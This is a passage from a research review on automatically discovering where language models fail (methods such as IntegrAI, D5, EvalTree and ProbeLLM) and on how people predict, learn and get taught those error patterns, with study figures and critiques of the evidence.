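### Four ways to search

The researchers then hid the labels and tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover the known patterns. All four used GPT-4o to write their descriptions.

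- **Direct prompting** gives GPT-4o all the questions that the model got wrong and asks what they have in common. The prompt asks for specific properties and rules out vague words such as "complex".
- **D5**, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2023 to describe how two collections of text differ, compares the questions the model got wrong with those it got right. GPT-4o proposes up to 20 descriptions. It then checks, question by question, whether each description fits a sample from both collections, and the method uses these checks to score the descriptions.
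- **IntegrAI** normally compares the AI with people. Here it assumed that the AI does well everywhere and searched for regions that contradict this. Each region had to contain between 3% and 20% of the questions, and the model had to be wrong on at least a third of them.
- **Mapper graphs** divide the questions' embeddings into overlapping bands by the length of the embedding vector, cluster the questions within each band, and link clusters that share questions. The method then merges linked clusters whenever this raises the product of coverage and error ratio.

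The last method multiplies a cluster's coverage by its error ratio to balance size against purity. Suppose a cluster has a coverage of 4% and an error ratio of 1, for a product of 0.04. If merging it with a neighbor gives a coverage of 10% and an error ratio of 0.6, the product rises to 0.06 and the method merges them.

To score the methods, the language model o3-mini rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Each known pattern received the rating of its best match, and the recall score is the average of these ratings. For the subject "abstract algebra", a description that mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups got a 4, and one about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning" got a 3. A person who rated the direct prompting results gave almost the same scores as o3-mini.

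The researchers considered a 4 detailed enough to teach. Descriptions with a 3 often left out something important and could mislead users.

| Errors searched | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
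| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting often scored close to 4, while IntegrAI's best score was 3.25. That score came from a second round of tests, in which the methods also received the model's written reasoning. Including the reasoning had mixed effects. Where it lowered the scores, the descriptions had shifted toward general remarks about how complex a problem was or how many steps it needed.

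Stringham and colleagues conclude that prompting works better than searching among embeddings, but the table only partly supports this. D5 also relies on prompting, and its average was about the same as IntegrAI's. Mapper graphs, which rely on embeddings, had both the highest and the lowest scores in the table.

The two highest scores are the least informative because every mathematics subject in MMLU counted as a known pattern. A method could have scored well there by listing the questions' topics, without learning anything about which questions the model got wrong.

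A larger problem is that recall doesn't penalize false patterns. A method that returned all 49 school standards as weaknesses would get a nearly perfect score on MathCAMPS with a useless list. Direct prompting is especially prone to reporting false patterns because the prompt leaves out the questions the model got right. It might report word problems as a weakness just because most of the questions are word problems. The researchers acknowledge that they had no automatic way to judge a method's full list of patterns.

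### Weakness profiles

*EvalTree*, from the same year, does test for false patterns. It produces a weakness profile, a set of plain-language descriptions of what a model is bad at. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, for instance, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of those about combinations and arrangements of elements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

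The method first arranges the questions in a tree:

1. A language model writes down the capability that each question requires, leaving out the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns these notes, and not the questions themselves, into embeddings.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the notes into groups, divides each group again, and continues until every question stands alone.
4. Working upward from the single questions, a language model describes each group by summarizing the groups inside it.

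EvalTree then searches the tree from the top for groups where the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the developer chooses. It reports a group only if every sufficiently large subgroup is also below the threshold. For example, if a model does badly on algebra as a whole but well on basic operations, EvalTree doesn't report "algebra". It continues down the tree and may report "abstract algebra" instead.

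EvalTree groups the questions by descriptions from the start, so it avoids much of IntegrAI's difficulty in describing its regions. But it can find only weaknesses that follow the capabilities in those descriptions. If a model fails whenever a question contains an irrelevant sentence, EvalTree would probably miss the pattern because the descriptions wouldn't include that detail.

Zeng and colleagues tested their weakness profiles on new questions. They used a language model to pick out every new question that required a capability in the profile, then measured the tested model's accuracy on those questions. If a listed weakness weren't real, the model would be about as accurate on those questions as it usually is. Accuracy was lower on the weaknesses EvalTree named than on those from two earlier methods. In a second test, the researchers simulated a model with ten planted weaknesses, and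 EvalTree's profile matched them better than the other methods' profiles did for most profile lengths.

Weaknesses found on one set of mathematics problems also appeared on a separate set of college problems. This is encouraging for teaching, since users' questions will differ from those in the benchmark. But most of the models tested were small. The researchers also did not correct for the many groups they examined, so some reported weaknesses may be due to chance. They tested whether the profiles were useful by choosing training data with them, not by showing them to users.

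### Writing new questions to find new errors

EvalTree depends on a benchmark whose questions the model still gets wrong fairly often. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that writes its own questions. It starts from a few existing ones and either moves to a topic unlike those it has tried or makes small changes to a question to see whether the failure recurs. The language model that writes the questions can search the web and run code to establish the right answers, so that a bad question isn't counted as a failure of the model being tested.

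The method has to divide a limited number of attempts between topics that have already produced failures and topics it has hardly explored. It gives each question *v* that it might develop further a score:

score(v) = E(v) / N(v) + β · √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

Here *N(v)* is the number of new questions the method has already written from *v*, *E(v)* is how many of those the model got wrong, *N(u)* is the same count for *u*, the question that *v* came from, and β controls how much the method favors unexplored topics. Suppose β is 0.5 and *N(u)* is 22. A question that has led to 6 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. A question with no failures in 2 attempts scores 0 + 0.62 = 0.62, so the method tries that one next.

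ProbeLLM then groups the failures using both the question and a description of what went wrong. To get a description of each group, it gives a language model typical failures and failures near the group's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. Like the contrasting questions in the 2021 teaching study, these pairs help show where the pattern ends, a check that direct prompting lacks.

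The method can't show how much a pattern matters to users. Starting from MMLU, it found errors on 38% of the questions it put to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% of those it put to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see because the method searches for failures. A developer also can't use them to work out what share of a user's errors a pattern covers.

### Where current models fail

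The best evidence on recent models comes from tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in groups of four closely related ones. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four related questions.

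Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. The 73% share is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions included an image. Even so, the figures imply that models failed on questions with images about twice as often as on the others.

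In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness on 2,876 questions about images. They kept a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly, and they removed questions that were already easy for models. A model passed a question if at least one of three tries was right. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, passed 65.6% of all questions but only 27.5% of those on counting. Misreading the input image was again the most common type of error in *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning.

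Together, these tests make it reasonable to teach users to check any count of objects in a picture. The lesson is short, users can easily tell when it applies, and they can usually check the count themselves. It is much less clear how often the lesson would prevent an error, because both sets of questions favored cases that some model had gotten wrong. Neither set shows how often a model would miscount the objects in a user's own photographs.

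Failures on expert questions need more careful checking. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers to six physics benchmarks, and 63% of the error cases they audited came from faults in the benchmarks, such as wrong solutions or ambiguous questions. These faults cause a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, about one apparent error in 11 is false for a model that is wrong on 30% of questions, but about half are false for a model that is wrong on only 3%. A search for the better model's failure regions could then mostly find errors in the key.

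Some developers publish specific weaknesses of current models. *Humanity's First Exam*, from Google, covers models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *HumanSightBench*, from ByteDance's Seed team, reports that Seed-Evolving passed 26.0% of the counting questions and 53.8% of the color questions. Ordinary users could learn a good deal from these figures, but both papers are technical reports for people who build and test models. Users do see the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it doesn't identify the kinds of cases where it makes them.

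### Whether rarer errors leave less to teach

On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one group above the cutoff and GPT-3.5 had five. Among the Claude 3 models, Opus, the largest, had four, and Sonnet and Haiku had seven each. Better models would have fewer groups above a fixed cutoff even if their errors were just as concentrated, so these counts don't show that their errors are more scattered.

Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of the questions in some group, for an error ratio of 0.67, and its successor makes a quarter as many errors on every kind of question. The successor is wrong on 10% of the group, so the error ratio falls to 0.11 and the group no longer meets the cutoff, even though it still contains the same share of all errors. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o's one group contained 11.2% of its errors, while GPT-3.5's five groups each contained 7.5% on average.

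Stringham and colleagues accept that finding the rare failures of very accurate models may require a lower cutoff. A lower cutoff would also change what users should be taught. Where a model is right 90% of the time, telling users to ignore it would make most of them less accurate, but telling them to check its answer can still help if checking is quick. The same applies to questions with images in *Humanity's First Exam*. If a model is wrong on 3% of all the questions and 73% of its errors are on those with images, it is wrong on just under 4% of the image questions. That error rate is far too low for users to ignore its answers, though someone who needs an exact count might still want to check.

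The number of groups fell, but this was found only in models that are now old, and the fall is partly a result of the cutoff. The claim that current models have fewer patterns worth teaching is an inference. It seems likely for patterns where the advice would be to ignore the model, and much less certain for patterns where the advice would be to check it.

Errors can also be hard to predict because they are inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

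error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can come from bias, which means giving the same wrong answer every time, or from variance, which means giving different answers. In models from 2025, the share of error from variance rose with the length of the reasoning. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

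Inconsistent errors can still form a failure region, since a model can get half the questions of some kind wrong even if nobody can predict which half. But they make it harder for users to learn from experience, because the model may correctly count the mugs in a picture and miscount them an hour later. The top five models in *Humanity's First Exam* could solve every group of questions when allowed several tries, so many of their failures were probably of this kind. Without knowing a model's failure regions, users could find some of these errors by asking again and comparing the answers, but they wouldn't find mistakes the model makes every time.

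### How lessons go out of date

Su and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra, on the same questions. The figures show how many questions of each kind the models passed.

| Kind of question | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recognition | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Basic recognition requiring fine distinctions | 40.0% | 76.0% |
| Color | 37.2% | 65.4% |
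| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

A user who had learned not to trust the first model on basic recognition would have been mostly wrong about the second, though what they had learned about counting would still have applied. The change from 30% to 90% may be based on very few questions, since all eight models' scores in that row are multiples of ten, but the other rows also show uneven progress. Without a new test, users cannot know which of their lessons still apply.

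An outdated lesson does more harm when people can't do the task well themselves. Someone who keeps recounting objects after the model has learned to count wastes a little time. But a person who is right on 60% of some kind of tax question may have learned to ignore a model that is right on 50%. If the next version is right on 90%, a person who still ignores it will be right 30 percentage points less often than if they relied on it.

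Some evidence suggests that weaknesses carry over from one model to another. *CritICL* (2026) compared weak and strong models and found that their most common types of failure ranked similarly within a family, but much less so across families. The models differed in size, so the result is only indirect evidence about successive releases. In *FailureScope*, Saban grouped 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models failed them. Predictions from these groups scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that models share many weaknesses, but it could also mean that some tasks are harder for every model.

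EvalTree builds its tree from the questions alone, so a developer can reuse the tree for each release by running the new model on the same questions and recalculating the accuracy of each group. This works only while the questions remain hard enough to produce errors. Google is therefore running a public competition until December 15, 2026, for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and Rojas reports that Google expects to use winning entries in later versions of the exam.

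## How people predict a language model's errors from what they have seen

Users of a language model see how it does on a few questions and guess how it would do on others, usually before anyone tells them where it fails. A lesson about the model's weaknesses helps mainly where those guesses are wrong. Guessing well is hard because, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn success into failure.

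### Generalizing from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this kind of guessing a formal definition, the human generalization function:

b(x | x′, f)

Here *f* is a model, *x′* is a question a person has seen it answer, and *x* is a different question. The function gives the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer *x* correctly. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may become more confident that it can do elementary mathematics, without changing their mind about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

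The researchers measured such beliefs with 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. The tasks were the MMLU subjects and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems meant to be difficult for language models. Crowdworkers estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, and nobody learned which model the answers came from.

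In a pilot survey, most random pairs changed nobody's beliefs, so the researchers collected the main data in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from those it ranked highest. They collected 18,972 examples in total, including 492 test pairs that at least eight people had judged.

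People's generalizations were fairly predictable. BERT scored 0.81 at predicting which test pairs would change people's beliefs, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and GPT-4, with ten examples in its prompt, scored 0.64.

For randomly chosen pairs of questions, BERT predicted that a wrong answer to the first would be more likely than a right one to change people's beliefs about the second, with average chances of 46% and 32%. One pair had a basic question about color followed by a complex one about chemistry. BERT predicted that a right answer about color would hardly affect what people expected on the chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would.

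### How a better model can give worse results

If people choose what to ask a model, its accuracy in use depends on their choices as well as its abilities. Vafa and colleagues write this accuracy as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where *h* is the share of the user's questions that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. An ordinary benchmark uses the same questions for every model, but here *h* can change with the model.

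In their illustration, two models can both do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds and tests both models on one multivariable problem. The weaker model fails, so the user gives it only the arithmetic. The stronger model succeeds, so the user assumes it can do all the mathematics and gives it all 300 questions.

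| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user asks | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model answers every question that the weaker one can, but its accuracy in use is lower. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, the user gets 150 points with the stronger model and 100 with the weaker one. If a wrong answer loses five points, the user loses 300 points with the stronger model and still gains 100 with the weaker one.

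### Whether real models showed this reversal

Vafa and colleagues tested eight models by comparing their answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. They scored each prediction by

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the predicted belief, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the average by its highest possible value. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above a certain level of confidence, α / (1 + α). At α = 1 that threshold is 50%, and at α = 99 it is 99%. The table shows four of the models at these two thresholds, with higher scores being better.

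| Model | Score at 50% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this is weak. At 99%, right answers have almost no weight, so a model's score is close to people's average doubt about the questions it got wrong. The scores for GPT-4 and Alpaca both imply that people would give the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The two scores differ by only one or two percentage points, and each comes from 500 pairs of questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

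The score also leaves out how many questions a model gets wrong. Suppose GPT-4 fails on 20 questions in 100 and Alpaca on 60. Users who accepted a little over 60% of each model's wrong answers would accept about 12 from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca. Users who correctly think one model is better than another will also have more confidence in it on every question, including the ones it gets wrong.

The mathematics example proves that a reversal is possible, but these scores don't show that GPT-4 caused one. All eight models are old, so their ranking is now only of historical interest. The mistaken inferences behind the example are better documented. People who saw Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. Current models still fail on some tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture, so users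 can still make this kind of mistake.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller survey with questions on high school chemistry and logical deduction. They told people that the answers came from either humans or AI systems, but not which. People's predictions were more accurate when the answers came from a human. In MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, Rambachan says this is because language models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would".

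### Expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests, more specifically, that people judge an AI as they would a student, assuming that it has a general level of ability and that some problems are harder than others. For students, failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones are the most informative results. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. If a student is equally likely to be either, one failure on an easy problem lowers the chance that the student is strong from 50% to about 5%, while a failure on a hard problem lowers it only to 31%. Success on a hard problem raises it to 86%, and success on an easy one to 55%.

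Such reasoning goes wrong if the AI finds different problems hard. Dreyfuss and Raux call the mistake human projection and express it as

perceived difficulty = λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for the AI)

A person with λ = 1 assumes that the AI struggles with exactly what people struggle with, while a person with λ = 0 knows what is hard for the AI.

Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and a sample of adults 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. The model solved 82% of them and the adults solved 67%. How hard a problem was for people barely predicted whether the model would solve it. Another 911 people then estimated the model's chances on a selection of these problems. Their estimates fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to 65% for the hardest, while the model's actual success rate stayed near 80%. They therefore overestimated the model on easy problems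 and underestimated it on hard ones.

Participants also learned how the model had done on one problem before predicting its result on another. Their reactions followed the pattern for students. The regressions imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest, and that a failure on one of the easiest lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

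A further experiment suggests that experience doesn't fully correct this. People decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, and using the AI for everything gives up little more than one right answer in 20 compared with the best policy. Still, the result suggests that a product's design affects which mistaken beliefs its users hold before a lesson.

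People may also judge an AI by how human its mistakes seem. In a third experiment, about 900 parents and expectant parents saw a chatbot misunderstand parenting questions. Some participants saw misunderstandings a reasonable person might have, and the rest saw stranger ones. A separate group of parents had rated all these answers as equally useless. Afterward, 49% of participants who saw the reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction because most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

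### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

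Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it drew the right one. The software picked a random price for each diagram, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because participants paid the random price rather than their bid, they had good reason to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Both drops were statistically significant. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.16).

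To explain this, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between alignment and clarity. An AI's pattern of errors is aligned if it matches what the user expected, and clear if the user is confident about where the AI will succeed and fail. Alignment makes clarity easier because users need fewer examples to confirm what they already expect. But a surprising pattern can also become clear if users have enough experience or if it is easy to notice. In the experiment, a tool that failed on all the simplest diagrams was surprising but not confusing, so people may not have minded.

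The researchers proposed this distinction after seeing their results and have not tested it. They suggest an experiment in which errors depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. If they are right, users may accept a strange weakness as long as someone explains it clearly.

The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The difference between easy and hard errors had a standard error of about one cent, so the true effect could be as large as the effect of seeing two more errors. On a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard ones. We also can't tell from the average bid whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams should bid less on those and more on complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out.

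Bids also changed little with the number of errors. A person who expected to write a good enough prompt 60% of the time should bid 27 cents for a tool with a 90% success rate and 15 cents for one with a 50% success rate. The average bid after five errors was 21 cents.

### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how fast people's beliefs about an AI change, and whether those beliefs carry over when people use the same AI for a different task. In the study's controlled simulations, 240 people used an AI that followed a script. The AI was right on 30% of questions about whether a sentence contained a grammar mistake, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures.

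Each participant did ten cases of each task, and the order of the tasks varied. On each case, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

Participants who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI than others started the next with about 3 points more. Part of this could reflect general optimism about AI, but the AI's accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's expectations in an analysis that left out their earlier beliefs. Because the order of tasks was random, this is good evidence that experience with one task affected what people expected on another.

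Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational person would judge a model afresh on each task. This standard seems too strict, since a model that is bad at one thing may well be bad at others. But it is hard to know which abilities go together. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks and found that some abilities people expect to be related were uncorrelated in models. Most of the models were small, so this may not be true of today's leading ones.

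Within each task, beliefs moved in the right direction but too slowly. The researchers compared each change with the step that Bayes' rule prescribes:

step = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *t* is the number of outcomes seen so far, including this one. *n₀* represents how firmly the person held their initial belief, as if they had already seen that many cases. Suppose someone with *n₀* = 9 initially believes that the AI is right 70% of the time, and it gets the first case wrong. The step is (0 − 0.7) / 10, so their belief should fall by 7 percentage points. Participants changed their beliefs about half as much as the formula prescribes.

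To estimate *n₀*, the researchers had asked participants in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their minds. Participants changed their minds about half as much as their predictions implied. However, many of those predictions were inconsistent, and the researchers could use fewer than half of the cases in their strictest analysis. Errors in the remaining predictions would make people seem slower to change their minds than they were.

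People's beliefs also affected whether they let the AI answer. Going by the figures, 10 points more confidence in the AI raised the odds that they would by about 21%, while 10 points more confidence in themselves lowered the odds by about 14%. People who start a new task with a mistaken belief are therefore likely to act on it.

### What people notice in a translation system's errors

People can learn some error patterns without any teaching. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people using a system that translated spoken French into written English. Each participant worked through 16 short passages, each with a question about its content. Participants could send any sentence to a professional for retranslation before a separate AI answered the question from the translation.

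Participants earned 12 points for a right answer, minus an equal share for each sentence they sent, so with a four-sentence passage they kept 9 points if they sent one sentence and none if they sent all four. They lost 6 points for a wrong answer. The researchers had chosen 11 passages where a translation error led to a wrong answer and 5 where the translation was good enough. Someone who accepted every translation would have finished with −6 points, while participants averaged 45.

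People with intermediate or fluent French scored higher with practice. People with only basic French sent more and more sentences for retranslation but did not get better at choosing which ones to send. Of the four kinds of error Han and colleagues compared, participants improved fastest on translations that were incomplete or unnatural and on errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. They handled errors with rare words and names fairly well from the start.

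Participants did worst with errors related to a passage's topic. The system translated passages about science better than those about sports, and participants knew every passage would be about one or the other. The researchers suspect that people didn't think about the topic while working. Many participants in the 2021 teaching study also had trouble identifying topics.

Highlighting likely errors improved people's answers but not their judgment. Participants who saw the highlights got 70% of the questions right, compared with 65% for those with no help, but they sent so many highlighted sentences for retranslation that their average score was lower, at 39 points compared with 47. Those who saw a transcript of the French got 68% right and scored 50. These differences are only suggestive, because each group had 15 people, with as few as four at each level of French.

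### Choosing lessons that correct expectations

Coverage and error ratio measure how much a model fails in a group of cases, but not whether users already expect those failures. Most people soon learn for themselves that garbled translations are unreliable, so a warning about them would add little. A warning about sports would be more useful, even if both groups contained the same number of errors.

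A developer could find where users misjudge a model by asking untaught users to predict its results on a sample of questions, as Dreyfuss and Raux did, and comparing the predictions with its accuracy on each kind of question. This is easier than observing whether people rely on the model, and it would help with the 2021 teaching method, which needs an estimate of people's habits before teaching. The developer would have to repeat the survey periodically because both models and users' expectations change.

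Users will generalize from lessons too, so lessons need clear limits. If one wrong answer about chemistry makes people doubt a model's knowledge of metabolism, a teaching example that shows a failure can make them distrust the model on cases it handles well. Pairing each failure with a similar case that the model gets right would help prevent this. For a model with many uses, each lesson should also name its task, or users may apply it to other tasks.

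Teaching users about a small gap between a model's expected and actual accuracy can be more useful than teaching them about a large one. On the hardest mathematics problems, people estimated that GPT-3.5 had a 65% chance of being right, and it solved about 80%. But they solved only around a fifth of those problems themselves, so they had good reason to use the model even though they underestimated it. On the easiest problems, they expected about 90% and the model again solved about 80%. This smaller gap would lead someone who can solve 85% of the easy problems to wrongly defer to the model.

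## Teaching people the failure patterns of language models

In the exam trial by Mozannar and colleagues, lessons on GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses did not make people more accurate. Stringham and colleagues suspected that people had learned something their exam scores couldn't show. For example, someone may learn that a model is bad at chemistry but know even less chemistry than the model. They will probably still use its answer, so their score won't change.

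The researchers therefore proposed instead to measure whether users can tell when the model is likely to be wrong. Users don't have to answer the question themselves, so not knowing enough chemistry can't hide what they have learned about the model.

### Judging the same questions before and after a lesson

To allow a comparison with the earlier trial, Stringham and colleagues reused its MMLU questions and the descriptions that IntegrAI had written. Their study had three stages:

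1. Participants read 20 questions. For each, they said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain, and gave a reason.
2. They read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and practiced applying them, with feedback.
3. They judged the same 20 questions again, without feedback.

Five of the questions matched none of the descriptions. The researchers added these to see whether people would apply the lessons too widely.

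In a pilot with six crowdworkers, some gave nonsensical reasons and others assumed they could use resources besides the AI. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six people to have understood the task. They instead recruited 20 people they could talk to directly, a mix of doctoral students in language processing and their friends.

After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants scored higher. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large by the usual standard (Cohen's d = 0.88). People without graduate-level training in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the others. The results varied widely by subject.

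| Subject of the question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Matched no description | 0% | 63% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Marketing | 50% | 67% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

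Scores rose in nine of the 14 subjects and fell in four. The descriptions mentioned eight of the nine subjects where scores rose and none of the four where they fell. In those four, people seem to have applied a description meant for something else.

According to one description, the model does well on questions related to sociology. The researchers think people applied this to moral scenarios, where the right prediction was that the model would fail. Participants predicted failure there 16 times before the lesson and three times after it, and the percentages imply 25 judgments each time. According to another description, the model does badly on math and "quantitative calculations". People probably applied this to statistics and machine learning, where the right prediction was that the model would succeed.

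The second mistake is understandable. Statistics questions often involve quantitative calculations, so a careful reader who takes the description literally will get them wrong. IntegrAI doesn't check its descriptions for such exceptions.

### How much the lesson explains

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from judging the same questions a second time. A good control group would receive equally long lessons about a different model's strengths and weaknesses. If that group improved less, the difference would have to come from the information about this model.

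The five questions that matched no description are a bigger problem. The expected response to them was apparently "uncertain", which people could hardly have known before they read the descriptions. Their score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%, which would raise the overall score by about 16 points if every question had equal weight. The average gain was between 11 and 20 points, so the other 15 questions may have added little or nothing on net. Gains in subjects such as global facts would then have roughly canceled the losses in subjects such as moral scenarios.

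Recognizing that no lesson applies is a useful skill, and people still failed at it more than a third of the time, but it is a different skill from predicting the model's failures.

The score also seems to measure whether people followed the lesson, which isn't quite the same as predicting GPT-3.5's answers. An appendix describes the correct options as those "based on the onboarding", and the figures imply that the study counted every question on moral scenarios as one the model would fail. The study is therefore better evidence that people can apply what they have just read than that they can foresee a model's errors. Its participants were also unusually easy to teach, since many studied language models for a living and could ask the researchers about anything unclear.

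### Predictions and decisions

Stringham and colleagues are right that team accuracy can hide what people learn about an AI. However, their study asked people whether they would use the AI, which requires them both to predict whether it will be right and to decide whether to rely on it. GPT-3.5 was right on 42% of the questions about global facts. Someone who would otherwise guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so they should use the model even though it usually fails, but the study would count that choice as a mistake.

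Asking people how likely the model is to be right, as Dreyfuss and Raux did, would avoid this. The researchers could then record separately whether people used the model's answer.

People may also act differently from how they say they would. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people rely on an AI partly because they want to save time or reduce their workload. Participants could answer "would not use AI" without having to do any extra work. A student with an essay due in an hour might know as much about the model's weaknesses as the participants did and still use it.

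The new measure is most useful for finding which part of the teaching failed. If people can't predict the model's errors after a lesson, the lesson needs improving. If they can but their decisions don't improve, a better description of the errors won't help.

### A warning that applies to every question

Most people who learn about language models get more general lessons. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested one such lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school.

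The lesson explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word and showed how to write a clear prompt. It then listed things ChatGPT does badly, including mathematics, logic and reasoning about the real world, with screenshots of mistakes. It warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when wrong and that its errors are hard to predict. It advised students to ask a question more than once, request ChatGPT's reasoning and check facts elsewhere. Students spent about four minutes reading the lesson. The control group read only the opening section, on what ChatGPT is and what it is good for.

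All the students then saw eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger pupils, each with an answer from GPT-4o. Four answers were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, they could accept GPT-4o's answer or choose one of four others.

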